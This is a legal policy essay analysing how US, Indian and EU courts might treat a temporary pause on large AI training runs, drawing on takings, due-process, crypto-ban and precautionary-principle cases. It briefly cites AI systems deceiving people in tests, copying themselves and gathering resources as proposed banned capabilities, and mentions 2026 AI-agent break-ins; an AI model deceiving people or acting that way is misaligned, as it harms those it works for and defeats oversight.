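Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have argued at length about the drawbacks of clarity. In 2024 a user called TsviBT questioned in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* whether the difficulty of defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, is an obstacle to banning it. Courts routinely apply imprecise definitions.

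A corporate lawyer replied in September 2025 with *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. She argues that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about a machine that could end civilization. She especially criticizes proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. Nuclear agreements use measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. She wants equivalent limits for AI capabilities, such as copying itself, gathering resources or systematically deceiving people.

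The Sanders-Casar bill partly follows that advice. Its ban on "precursor" traits targets abilities that appear before a disaster, including the ability to deceive humans. But the ban needs a measurable threshold, like the kilograms, because even today's chatbots can deceive someone in a test. The bill's other definition of superintelligence, a system able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, refers to a capability and so could apply before a disaster. Prosecutors would still struggle to prove that a system had this capability, because testing it directly would be too dangerous.

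The lawyer is also skeptical of compute thresholds. She expects policymakers to choose them because they are easy to measure, and company lawyers to find ways around them, much as multinationals avoid tax without breaking the law. But a commenter who works in Tokyo wrote that Japan's tax authority deters avoidance by keeping the limits of its rules ambiguous and punishing companies that violate their spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't let them exploit loopholes in those answers. He would give an AI regulator the same discretion.

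American courts would not let prosecutors jail an engineer who stayed under a compute threshold but violated its spirit, though they tolerate less precise rules in civil law. Since 2010 the federal tax code has denied tax benefits to transactions without real economic substance, and a company that breaks this rule can't escape the penalty by showing good faith. Congress could write a similar rule for training. Suppose a developer splits a project into two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations and merges the results. Each run is legal under the test statute, although the total is 1.2 × 10^26. A civil rule could let the agency add the runs together, while prison terms applied only to a single run above the threshold. That combination seems better than either a vague criminal law or a numerical threshold alone.

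The size of the penalty also matters because, the lawyer warns, companies treat fines as a business cost. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Over 24 months, that minimum comes to about $730 million, which a large developer might be willing to pay.

### When a regulation takes property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that destroys all economic use of land is usually a taking. For anything less, judges weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the Court let the city stop the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office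 tower on top of it:

- how much the rule costs the owner;
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it occupies the property or restricts a use for the public's benefit.

A pause most resembles the building moratoria in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A regional agency had stopped most construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the lake's clarity. Landowners argued that *Lucas* entitled them to payment because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the land regains its value when the ban ends. He applied *Penn Central* instead, but suggested that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

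Owners fared even worse in older cases about whole industries. In *Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), the Court rejected a New York brewer's challenge to wartime prohibition, which had made his beer illegal immediately. Congress had passed the original law ten days after the armistice, when the fighting was already over. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the government had not appropriated the brewery, only lowered its value by restricting its use. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied compensation to gold-mine owners whom the government had ordered to close in 1942 so that miners would move to more essential work. The order lasted until 1945, longer than the test statute would.

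### An idle data center

In this invented example, a developer spends $10 billion on a data center and expects it to earn $3 billion a year for five years, $15 billion in all, before the chips become obsolete. The pause begins on the day the data center opens.

If the data center stood empty for 24 months, the developer would lose $6 billion, or 40 percent of the expected income. It would collect $9 billion over the remaining three years and end up $1 billion short of its costs. But under the test statute, the developer could still run existing models for customers, train smaller ones or rent out the chips. If those uses earned $2 billion a year during the pause, it would lose $2 billion of the expected income, about 13 percent, and still make a profit of $3 billion.

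A claim for either loss would probably fail under *Penn Central*. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickyards in a residential area even though one owner said it cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. The developer's best argument is that Stevens relied on land regaining its value, whereas a chip that sits idle for two years loses two of its best years. But the Court wrote in *Lucas* that owners of business equipment should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

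A company that ordered its chips before anyone in Congress proposed a pause has a better claim to have had its expectations upset than one that ordered them in late 2026, after months of publicity about such bills. The data-center bill, S. 4214, would raise a harder property question than the test statute because its halt is "of unspecified length", as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* puts it. A judge can't assume that a half-built site will regain its value if nobody knows when building may resume. Even then, the owner could probably sell the land for another use.

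A company that won a takings claim would normally receive money while the pause stayed in force. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally shouldn't block a regulation when the owner can sue for compensation. The pause would remain lawful, but compensation would make it expensive, perhaps too expensive for Congress to renew.

### The hearing before a refusal

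Nobody has a right to an individual hearing about a general law. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court rejected a Denver property owner's complaint that Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city without giving the owner a hearing. A developer therefore can't demand a hearing on whether 10^26 is a sensible threshold, or on whether the Sanders-Casar pause should cover its project. The right to be heard applies when officials decide one company's application, as they would under the test statute.

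Even then, the developer must show that it had a legally protected interest to lose. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a right to a hearing over a benefit only with a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not a mere hope of receiving it. Mark and Scher call the due-process problems of approval rules negligible, but advise regulators to define exactly what entitlement a laboratory has and when it begins. The test statute gives the agency unlimited discretion, so a court could find that developers have no entitlement. If Congress added clear grounds for refusal, as the free-speech cases suggest it should, a developer that met every condition could claim a right to the license. The government would give up some control over the procedure, but the law would be easier to defend. That trade is worthwhile because providing fair hearings would burden the government much less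 than losing the statute.

A court would decide how much of a hearing to require by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of better procedures, and the burden on the government. A training license is worth a great deal and the evidence is technical, which favors letting the developer see the agency's reasoning and answer it. The Constitution probably wouldn't require a trial with live witnesses before every refusal.

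Some of the evidence might be classified, as it was in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy site, and President Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that the government owed the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not have to disclose the classified material. An agency that followed *Ralls* would avoid the mistake that Judge Lin found in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It would also need to move quickly, because eight months of exchanging documents would use up a third of the law's term.

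### What happens while the case is pending

A developer that waited for a final judgment might win after the pause was over, so it would immediately ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continues. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about whales and Navy sonar, the Supreme Court set out what a challenger must show:

1. it is likely to win the case;
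2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships favors it;
4. the order would serve the public interest.

Lost money usually isn't irreparable harm, because a court can award it later. But a company generally can't recover lost profits from the federal government, and some judges treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable. A developer with a plausible free-speech claim could show irreparable harm more easily, because the Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly qualifies. The developer would still have to file promptly, since a court denied xAI an injunction in Minnesota because the company had delayed.

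The government could point to irreparable harm of its own. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would finish a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, in about 35 days. If a judge suspended the law for six weeks, the developer could complete that run, and a later ruling for the government would not undo the training. The Supreme Court has not decided whether prosecutors can punish a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court later reversed. Two justices took opposite sides on the question in 1982. A careful trial judge might therefore let the developer prepare a run but not start it, or give the government a few days to appeal before any order took effect.

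An injunction against the pause would probably help only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), after several trial judges had issued nationwide orders blocking President Trump's restrictions on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held six to three that federal judges probably lack the power to issue orders broader than the plaintiffs need. Justice Barrett's opinion left room for class actions and did not decide whether judges may still set aside a federal agency's rule for everyone.

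The limit matters less here than it did in the birthright citizenship dispute, which affected families all over the country. Only a handful of companies train models above 10^26 operations, and they could all join one lawsuit. If only one sued and won, it could train while its rivals waited, so they would sue within days.

A lawsuit over a pause could take anywhere from several months to several years. Judge Lin reached a final judgment for Anthropic in less than six months, which is fast. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case within nine months of the law's passage, but Congress had sent challenges straight to an appeals court and set a deadline for the sale. The challenge to Florida's social-media law is a better guide to a complicated case. The companies sued in 2021, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for more work.

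On an optimistic, invented timetable, a developer sues the day the test statute takes effect. The trial judge rules on the injunction in month 2, and an appeals court reviews that ruling in month 10. The trial judge issues a final judgment in month 16, and the appeals court is due to decide in month 28, four months after the law expires. A developer denied an injunction would have obeyed the pause for its full 24 months without a final appellate ruling on whether it was constitutional.

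Courts normally dismiss a challenge to an expired law as moot. They make an exception for disputes that end too soon to be fully litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a case about government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short. The developer would also need evidence that Congress was likely to pass another pause. A claim for compensation would survive the law's expiry but might take even longer to resolve. The Lake Tahoe landowners sued in 1984 over a moratorium that ended that year, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2002.

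## India: the cryptocurrency ruling and the freedom to trade

India's constitution expressly protects the freedom to do business, so a developer challenging a pause would start from a better position there than in the United States. American courts stopped giving that freedom much protection in the late 1930s, so a developer there needs a speech claim to have a good chance. In 2020 the Supreme Court of India relied on the freedom to do business to strike down a central bank order that had cut the cryptocurrency industry off from the country's banks. The central bank had studied the risks for five years before issuing the order, but it lost mainly because it could not show that any bank had yet been harmed.

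### Who can claim the freedom to trade

Article 19(1)(g) of the constitution gives all citizens the right to practice any profession and to carry on any occupation, trade or business. Article 19(6) lets the state limit that right by law if the restrictions are "reasonable" and serve "the interests of the general public". A complete ban can count as a reasonable restriction. Judges have treated a few activities, such as gambling and dealing in alcohol, as so harmful that nobody has a fundamental right to make a living from them.

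The freedom to trade belongs to citizens, and in 1963 a nine-judge bench held that a company is not a citizen. Indian companies avoid this problem by having a shareholder or director sue alongside them. OpenAI or Anthropic could try the same approach with an Indian shareholder in a local subsidiary. Otherwise, an American developer would have to rely on Article 14, which guarantees every person equality before the law and which Indian judges also use to strike down arbitrary rules.

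### The order of April 2018

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered the banks and other firms it regulates to stop dealing in virtual currencies and to stop serving anyone who did. These firms could no longer open accounts for crypto exchanges, lend against crypto tokens or transfer money for people buying and selling them, and they had three months to end existing relationships.

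Trading stayed legal, and people could still swap one cryptocurrency for another or pay any shop that accepted bitcoin. But exchanges earned their commissions in rupees and needed bank accounts to collect them. One of the exchanges that sued closed in March 2019, another stopped operating, and a third had about 120 million rupees stuck in a frozen account. CoinDCX survived by matching buyers with sellers, who then paid each other directly.

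The Internet and Mobile Association of India, a trade body, challenged the order, as did a group of exchange companies, their founders and some individual traders. They argued that virtual currencies were goods and not money, so the central bank had no authority over them. They also said that the bank had done no proper study and that it could have banned only fully anonymous currencies such as Monero. A modern business could not survive without access to banking, they argued, and only a legislature could outlaw a lawful trade.

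### What the central bank was allowed to do

Justice V. Ramasubramanian (2020), writing for three judges in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India*, rejected most of these arguments. He reviewed definitions from regulators and courts around the world and concluded that virtual currencies can serve some of the functions of money even though no government has to recognize them. The Reserve Bank manages the currency and the payment system, so it could act against anything that might threaten them. He added that a power to regulate can include a power to prohibit.

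He also held that the Reserve Bank may act preventively, without waiting for a run on a bank. He found that it had not acted hastily, because it had been examining virtual currencies since 2013 and had issued three public warnings. The law did not require it "to write a thesis". He gave its judgment unusual weight because Parliament has entrusted it with functions that even the government cannot perform. He refused to test the order against the lighter rules in Britain, Japan or the United States, reasoning that richer economies could absorb bigger shocks.

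Most of this would help an Indian government defend a pause. It could act on a risk before any disaster happened, without waiting for other countries. The Court's deference might not extend to a new AI agency, because it depended on the Reserve Bank's special status, which such an agency would lack.

### Why it still lost

Ramasubramanian wrote that having a power is different from how far one may use it. A business that loses its bank account effectively shuts down, so the Reserve Bank had a heavy burden to justify what it had done. He found that hobbyists had no claim because they were not carrying on a trade, and that professional traders still had other ways to use their holdings. But the exchanges had suffered "a deadly blow", and their founders could challenge this under Article 19(1)(g).

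He applied the four steps from *Modern Dental College*, the private medical schools case. The first step requires a proper purpose, and he noted that merely reciting "money laundering" or "black money" does not satisfy it. Merely reciting "existential risk" to justify a training pause would presumably not satisfy it either.

On alternatives, he discussed *Bank Mellat* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court struck down a Treasury order that cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear program. He didn't want to go as far as the British majority, but he asked whether the Reserve Bank had at least considered a milder measure before issuing its order. It had not. A 2018 report for the European Parliament had advised against cutting all ties between crypto businesses and the financial system, and recommended rules against money laundering instead.

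The Reserve Bank filled part of this gap during the lawsuit, because the Court ordered it to answer the challengers' proposals point by point. In September 2019 the Bank explained why it thought a shared monitoring dashboard, electronic identity checks, minimum capital and insurance would not be enough. The Court did not claim to know better on such technical questions. When the challengers argued that banning only anonymous currencies would be enough, Ramasubramanian left that question to experts.

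The Reserve Bank had to show "at least some semblance of any damage suffered by its regulated entities", and it showed none. *Supreme Court Decision on Regulation of Virtual Currencies* (2020), by the law firm AZB & Partners, explains that the Court set the order aside only because it was disproportionate, and that the Reserve Bank had not established any direct or indirect loss to banks from their dealings with exchanges. The Reserve Bank did have an example of harm, a fraud called GainBitcoin that had cost investors about 20 billion rupees, but the victims were customers, and it had justified its order as a way to protect banks.

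The unsettled legal status of crypto also weakened the Reserve Bank's case. Parliament had not banned the trade, the Reserve Bank insisted that it had not either, and government committees had produced two draft bills that took opposite positions. In those circumstances the Court would not accept a measure that almost wiped out the exchanges. *Let's Trade Crypto* (Dewan and Naik, 2020) describes the order as effectively a ban on trading. Dewan had argued the case for the exchanges, and this description goes further than the Court did, since Ramasubramanian found that the order was not a total prohibition. A developer could use that finding, because it shows that a rule can require serious justification without forbidding an activity outright.

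The Court accepted that a regulator may act before harm occurs but then faulted this one for showing no harm, which leaves some tension in the ruling. The best explanation is that exchanges had held bank accounts for years and had well over a million users, so any damage to banks should have begun to appear. That reasoning doesn't suit a danger that might first appear as a catastrophe. A government defending a pause would have to persuade the Court to treat such a danger differently.

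A developer would also worry about the timing. The Court refused to suspend the order while the case continued, and the exchanges won on 4 March 2020, almost 23 months after the order was issued. If a successful challenge to the test statute took as long, the developer would win about a month before the statute expired.

### Masks and ventilators

The following year, the Court upheld a ban in another case against the Reserve Bank. Akshay Patel ran a company that traded in medical protective equipment. Early in the pandemic, he arranged for his firm to broker a sale of such equipment from a Chinese supplier to an American buyer. India had banned the export of protective equipment, and a Reserve Bank rule from January 2020 barred Indian firms from brokering foreign sales of anything they weren't allowed to export from India. His bank told him in May that he couldn't go ahead. Patel argued that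 the goods would never enter India, so the sale couldn't reduce India's supplies.

In *Akshay N Patel v. Reserve Bank of India* (2021), Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, writing for three judges, ruled against Patel. Nobody disputed that India needed masks and ventilators. On suitability, he noted that international accounting rules record brokered goods as exports of the broker's country, so the Reserve Bank could reasonably treat them like ordinary exports. On necessity, he reasoned that each sale Patel arranged reduced the world supply, from which India might have wanted to buy. He also thought that Indian foreign exchange should not help wealthier countries hoard equipment.

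Patel had suggested letting traders apply for exemptions case by case. Chandrachud called the ban the only way to achieve the state's aim, but he didn't explain why exemptions would have failed. He also cited no figures showing that brokers had made equipment harder for India to obtain. By August 2020 the government was already allowing limited exports of some masks and unrestricted exports of medical coveralls. The Court demanded little evidence compared with the crypto ruling.

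The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the standard of proof. In 2020 the government had not settled on a policy, and the Reserve Bank acted alone against a lawful trade. In 2021 the government had already banned exports during a pandemic, and the Reserve Bank's rule followed that policy. Chandrachud also warned judges not to let constitutional rights become a weapon for private businesses against regulation in the public interest. A court that took this warning seriously would be less sympathetic to an AI developer than the 2020 court was to the crypto exchanges.

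Chandrachud settled two points that matter for a pause. Patel had argued that a total ban deserves closer scrutiny than a partial restriction, as some older cases suggest. Chandrachud answered that courts should apply the same four steps to every restriction, however severe. He also took the wording of the third step from the Court's 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. Under that wording, a milder measure defeats a law only if it would be "equally effective", whereas the crypto ruling had asked only whether a less invasive measure existed. Chandrachud's wording helps a government, which could accept that audits are milder than a pause and still argue that they work less well.

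### The ban on online money games

The *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act* (2025) is the closest Indian example of Parliament banning a digital industry outright. It forbids companies to offer online games played for money, including games of skill, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. It also bars banks from processing the payments. The government said that 450 million people were losing about 200 billion rupees a year on such games. The Reserve Bank lacked this sort of evidence in the cryptocurrency case, although the gaming figures were the government's own estimate.

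Gaming companies sued in several high courts, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court took over the cases. Since the 1950s the Court has held that gambling is not a trade protected by Article 19(1)(g), but that a competition that depends mainly on skill can be. The companies' main argument is that rummy and poker are games of skill, so a complete ban needs much stronger justification than a ban on gambling. They also argue that Parliament had no power to pass the Act, because the constitution leaves betting and gambling to the states.

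The latest related ruling went against the industry. Mitic (2026), in *India Supreme Court Allows States to Regulate Online Betting*, reported in June that the Court had held online gambling taxable, upheld state-level bans and warned that smartphones act as "virtual gambling houses". The ruling is a bad sign for the companies on the question of skill, but it leaves open whether Parliament may also ban these games. The Court does not appear to have ruled on the challenge to Parliament's 2025 Act.

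Even if the government won completely, the ruling might rest on the special status of gambling, which would limit its use in defending a pause. India could hardly put AI training in the same category, because in 2024 the cabinet approved more than 100 billion rupees for a national AI program that gives Indian developers subsidized computing power. The government would struggle to argue in court that an activity it subsidizes is inherently harmful, so it would have to argue that only the largest training runs are dangerous.

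### The test statute as a regulator's order

If India introduced the test statute's rules without going to Parliament, it would most likely act through CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, which can issue binding directions under the Information Technology Act. In 2022 CERT-In used that power to make data centers, cloud companies and other businesses report cyber incidents within six hours. It might now order data centers not to host any training run above 10^26 operations unless the developer had a license. This would work much like the crypto order, since it would stop customers by regulating their suppliers.

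The developer would first argue that CERT-In had no such power. The Reserve Bank's statutes expressly let it prohibit banks from entering into particular kinds of transaction. CERT-In's powers concern cybersecurity incidents, and a training run isn't one. The government could reply that a dangerous model causes incidents later and that the court read preventive powers generously in the crypto ruling, but the Reserve Bank had much clearer authority.

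The order would probably fail on proportionality anyway. Training a large model would still be lawful, just as trading crypto was. The government would have difficulty showing that the regulated firms had suffered damage, because data centers make money from training runs. Its case would be further weakened by its November 2025 AI governance guidelines, in which it concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. A developer would compare that statement with the contradictory draft bills on crypto. The license and the 24-month limit would help the government, since the Reserve Bank had offered the exchanges neither, but they probably wouldn't make up for the missing evidence of damage.

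A pause imposed through a less formal instrument, such as an advisory, would be even more vulnerable to challenge, because Article 19(6) allows only restrictions made by law. In March 2024 the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its permission before offering undertested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after criticism from the industry. If the ministry had tried to enforce the advisory, a company could have asked which statute authorized it.

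### The test statute as an Act of Parliament

An Act would remove several of these objections. Parliament can legislate on any subject that the constitution doesn't assign to the states, so its power to regulate training would be hard to dispute. Unlicensed runs would be illegal, so the developer could no longer argue that a regulator was stifling a lawful trade. The government would also have settled its position. Judges presume that an Act is valid and give legislatures wide latitude on economic policy.

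The Supreme Court can still strike down an Act of Parliament for lack of evidence. In *State of Maharashtra v. Indian Hotel and Restaurants Association* (2013), it struck down a state law that banned dance performances in ordinary bars while allowing them in more expensive hotels. The state said it was protecting women from exploitation. The Court found that the state's evidence didn't support the ban, which had put many of the dancers out of work. A developer could point to a similar inconsistency if the test statute stopped one large run while allowing many smaller ones that produced equally dangerous models.

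The test statute's licensing clause is a more immediate problem, because it sets no grounds for refusing a license. In *Dwarka Prasad v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1954), the Court struck down a rule that let officials grant or refuse licenses to sell coal as they saw fit. Adding the short list of grounds that American free-speech cases require would solve the problem in India too.

With that amendment, the Act would have a legitimate aim. The developer would then dispute whether the Act was suitable to achieve it. Indian developers have so far trained much smaller models than the leading American companies, so for the next two years the law would mainly stop foreign companies from using Indian data centers for their largest runs. Those companies could train elsewhere, and the developer would argue that the world would be no safer. The government could answer with the protective equipment case,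 in which the Court accepted that stopping one broker's sales served India's aim, even though those sales made almost no difference to the world's supply of masks.

The developer's best example of a milder measure would again be a containment rule. Under the 2021 wording, the government would need to show only that containment is less effective, and it could cite the Hugging Face break-in. At the final step, the pause's end date, the possibility of a license and the small number of companies affected would all favor the government. A well-drafted Act would therefore probably survive, though how comfortably would depend on what Parliament knew when it passed the law.

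### Evidence that would answer the 2020 objection

The crypto ruling suggests that a regulator must show harm to those it is charged with protecting. The Reserve Bank protected banks and could show harm only to investors. An AI agency should therefore have a statutory duty to protect the public, so that an attack on a hospital or a power company would count as relevant damage. CERT-In already receives reports of cyber incidents and could ask victims whether an AI agent was responsible. A year of such reports from Indian organizations would be more persuasive than the foreign incidents of 2026, although even those are stronger evidence than the Reserve Bank had in 2020, when the Court found no relevant damage.

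The government would also have to show that the damage is linked to the size of the training run. If most incidents were caused by models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the case for the threshold would be weaker, in India as in the United States.

The Reserve Bank explained its objections to milder measures only after the Court ordered it to. Before imposing a pause, an agency or parliamentary committee should compare it with audits, incident reporting and containment, and publish its reasons. This record would show a pattern of smaller harms from which judges could reasonably accept a prediction about larger ones, though it would not prove a risk of extinction.

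### A claim to free speech

An Indian developer could add a claim under Article 19(1)(a), which protects freedom of speech and expression. This right also belongs only to citizens, so a company would again need a shareholder or employee to bring the claim. No Indian court appears to have decided whether training a model is expression.

If challengers established that training is protected speech, the pause would be much harder to defend. Article 19(2) lists the only grounds for restricting speech, such as the security of the state, and the general public interest isn't one of them. In *Sakal Papers* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down rules that tied a newspaper's price to its number of pages, and it refused to let the government defend a limit on speech as a regulation of business. Preventing cyberattacks on the power grid could qualify as protecting the security of the state, but protecting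 jobs could not.

The closest case is *Bennett Coleman* (1972). The government had rationed imported newsprint because India was short of foreign currency, and it had also limited large newspapers to ten pages. The Court struck down the page limit. The exchanges cited the case in 2020 for the principle that a measure's effect on a right matters, whatever its purpose. A developer could compare a limit on computing power to the page limit, much as an American developer would compare it to Minnesota's ink tax. Both comparisons have the same weakness, since a training run can produce more than text.

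The government would also need to show that the danger was close. In *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), a dispute over a Tamil film about caste-based quotas, the Court said that the expected danger must not be remote or conjectural, and that the speech should be linked to it as closely as a "spark in a powder keg". Forecasts about future models would rarely meet that standard.

However, India is more tolerant than the United States of licensing speech in advance. In *K. A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970), the Court upheld the censorship of films before release, partly because films affect audiences so strongly, but insisted that censors have clear standards. So a developer that persuaded the Court to treat training as speech would not automatically defeat the license, but it would force the government to defend every ground for refusal under Article 19(2).

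## The European Union: business freedom and the precautionary principle

A developer challenging a pause in the European Union could rely, as in India, on a written right to do business. EU judges would probably require less evidence from the government than the Supreme Court of India did in the cryptocurrency case, because EU law lets authorities act against a serious risk before the science is settled. This rule, the precautionary principle, has helped bans on hormones, antibiotics and insecticides survive in court. But it does not make up for bad drafting, and the test statute's failure to specify when the agency may refuse a license would be a serious problem.

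### The freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The articles on expression and science have no such qualifier. Companies can claim the freedom themselves, without a shareholder suing alongside them. Under Article 52(1), a limit on any Charter right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary. It must also genuinely serve a public interest that the EU recognizes or protect other people's rights.

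In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice, which has the last word on EU law, showed how much regulation the EU's protection of business freedom allows. Sky, a pay-TV company, had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria, and said that licenses and production cost it several million euros a year. ORF, the public broadcaster, had agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute for news clips. An EU directive then limited the price to the extra cost of giving ORF access to the signal, which was zero. The Court upheld the directive, reasoning that authorities may restrict business in many ways for the public good and that lawmakers could put the public's access to information ahead of Sky's freedom of contract.

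If access to football highlights can outweigh the business freedom in Article 16, preventing attacks on hospitals surely can too. A developer would lose more from a pause than Sky did, since Sky could still sell its match broadcasts. But the test statute would leave a developer plenty of business, including from every model it had already trained.

Companies have done better in two other cases. In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), the London borough of Lewisham had contracted out its leisure services, and the staff ended up working for a private firm, Parkwood Leisure. Their contracts tied their pay to agreements between local councils and unions. Because Parkwood could not take part in those negotiations, the Court ruled that Britain could not bind it to future agreements, as this would damage the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business.

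The second case, *AGET Iraklis* (2016), is more useful to a developer. A Greek cement company wanted to close a plant and dismiss 236 people, and Greek law let the labor ministry block mass dismissals after considering the state of the labor market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The Court accepted that a state may require advance approval but objected to the criteria. Protecting the national economy wasn't a valid reason for the restriction, and the other two criteria were so vague that employers couldn't predict when the ministry would refuse and judges couldn't check whether it had refused properly. The test statute has no criteria at all, so a developer could raise the same objection about unpredictability and judicial review.

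In both cases the companies defeated national rules. The Court does not appear to have struck down an EU law under Article 16 alone, and it generally gives the EU legislature more room than it gives national governments. Even *The Freedom to Conduct a Business in the EU*, which promotes Article 16 as a way to advance European integration, advises reading the provision with its limitations in mind.

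### Freedom of science and expression

A developer would also invoke Article 13, under which scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The Charter's official explanations allow the same limits on research as on expression, despite this absolute wording. The best precedent for the developer is the Court's 2020 ruling against Hungary over a law that threatened the Central European University in Budapest. Hungary had required foreign universities to teach in their home countries as well, and to operate under a treaty between the two governments. The Court found that these conditions violated academic freedom and Article 16. It rejected Hungary's claim that they were needed to prevent fraud, because Hungary hadn't shown that the university posed that risk.

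A frontier training run has a weaker claim to protection than a university. It produces scientific knowledge, but a company usually pays for it to sell the result, and the test statute would not stop anyone from studying, teaching or publishing. A public laboratory that wanted to train a very large model for research would have a stronger claim than a company, but the agency could answer it by granting a license.

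Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information. EU judges would apply Article 52(1) whether or not they counted training as expression. They are also less suspicious of licenses than American judges are. The European Convention on Human Rights, which guides the reading of Article 11, expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas.

The strongest precedent for the government is probably *RT France v Council* (2022). Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments banned the Russian state broadcaster's channels for several months. RT France argued that the ban violated its freedoms of expression and business. The General Court, which hears most direct challenges by companies, disagreed, partly because the ban was temporary and reversible and let RT's staff continue other work, such as research and interviews. The case concerned wartime propaganda, which is very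 different from AI training. But the court upheld a temporary ban on what was clearly speech, and a 24-month limit on training is further removed from speech.

### How EU courts review precaution

*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes the principle as a basis for political action against severe or irreversible harm when scientific uncertainty prevents a full assessment of risks or costs. It began in environmental law, and the EU has extended it to public health and consumer safety. No EU court appears to have applied it to a computer program, but an attack that shuts down a hospital's systems endangers health.

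In *Fedesa* (1990), makers and distributors of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on giving cattle certain hormones to make them grow. They argued that the science showed the hormones to be safe and that a ban would create a black market. The Court declined to settle the scientific argument. It reasoned that EU governments were entitled to choose because national authorities had disagreed about the hormones. The Court said it would strike down such a choice only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, and that an important aim can justify even heavy financial losses for some traders.

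That wording is why EU legislation so rarely fails on proportionality. Judges still apply the four steps, but on complex technical questions they look for an obvious mistake instead of deciding for themselves which measure is best. The World Trade Organization's appeal body was less lenient about the hormones, and found in 1998 that the same ban had no proper risk assessment behind it.

*Pfizer* (2002) set a minimum standard of evidence for precautionary measures. In December 1998 EU governments withdrew permission to put four antibiotics in animal feed, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, and doctors wanted to keep related drugs in reserve for treating people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health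 in Denmark, which had asked for action.

The Court of First Instance, as the General Court was then called, upheld the ban. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's rulings, quotes the judges as writing that a risk assessment need not supply conclusive scientific evidence, but that action can't be based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The assessment must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Officials could depart from their own committee's advice if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific weight, and they could act before any patient fell ill. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment program, the court also rejected Pfizer's other complaints, including claims that the EU had failed to give proper reasons and had breached the company's legitimate expectations.

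On the same day, the court ruled in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned another of the four antibiotics. This time officials had not obtained a committee opinion on the drug, but the judges accepted that as an exception because officials had enough other scientific material.

Under *Pfizer*, a pause would be easier to justify by the risk of break-ins than by the risk of extinction. The break-ins of 2026 are not hypothetical, and a panel of experts could estimate how likely similar ones are. The evidence for extinction risk consists largely of surveys and arguments by analogy, and a court could regard a survey estimate as conjecture because no experiment has verified it. A careful legislature would therefore base the law on cyberattacks and loss of containment, and treat larger disasters as a reason for taking those seriously.

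*Afton Chemical* (2010) shows how the Court treats inconclusive studies. Afton made MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of gasoline. To protect health and cars' emission controls, the EU limited manganese in fuel to 6 milligrams per liter from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton complained that Parliament and the member states' governments had ignored the Commission's impact assessment. The Court held that the assessment did not bind them. It also held that lawmakers may restrict a product when the available studies leave the existence or extent of a risk uncertain but real harm remains likely, as long as they start from a comprehensive assessment using the most reliable data. The limit could also change as test methods improved, and the same reasoning would help defend an adjustable compute threshold.

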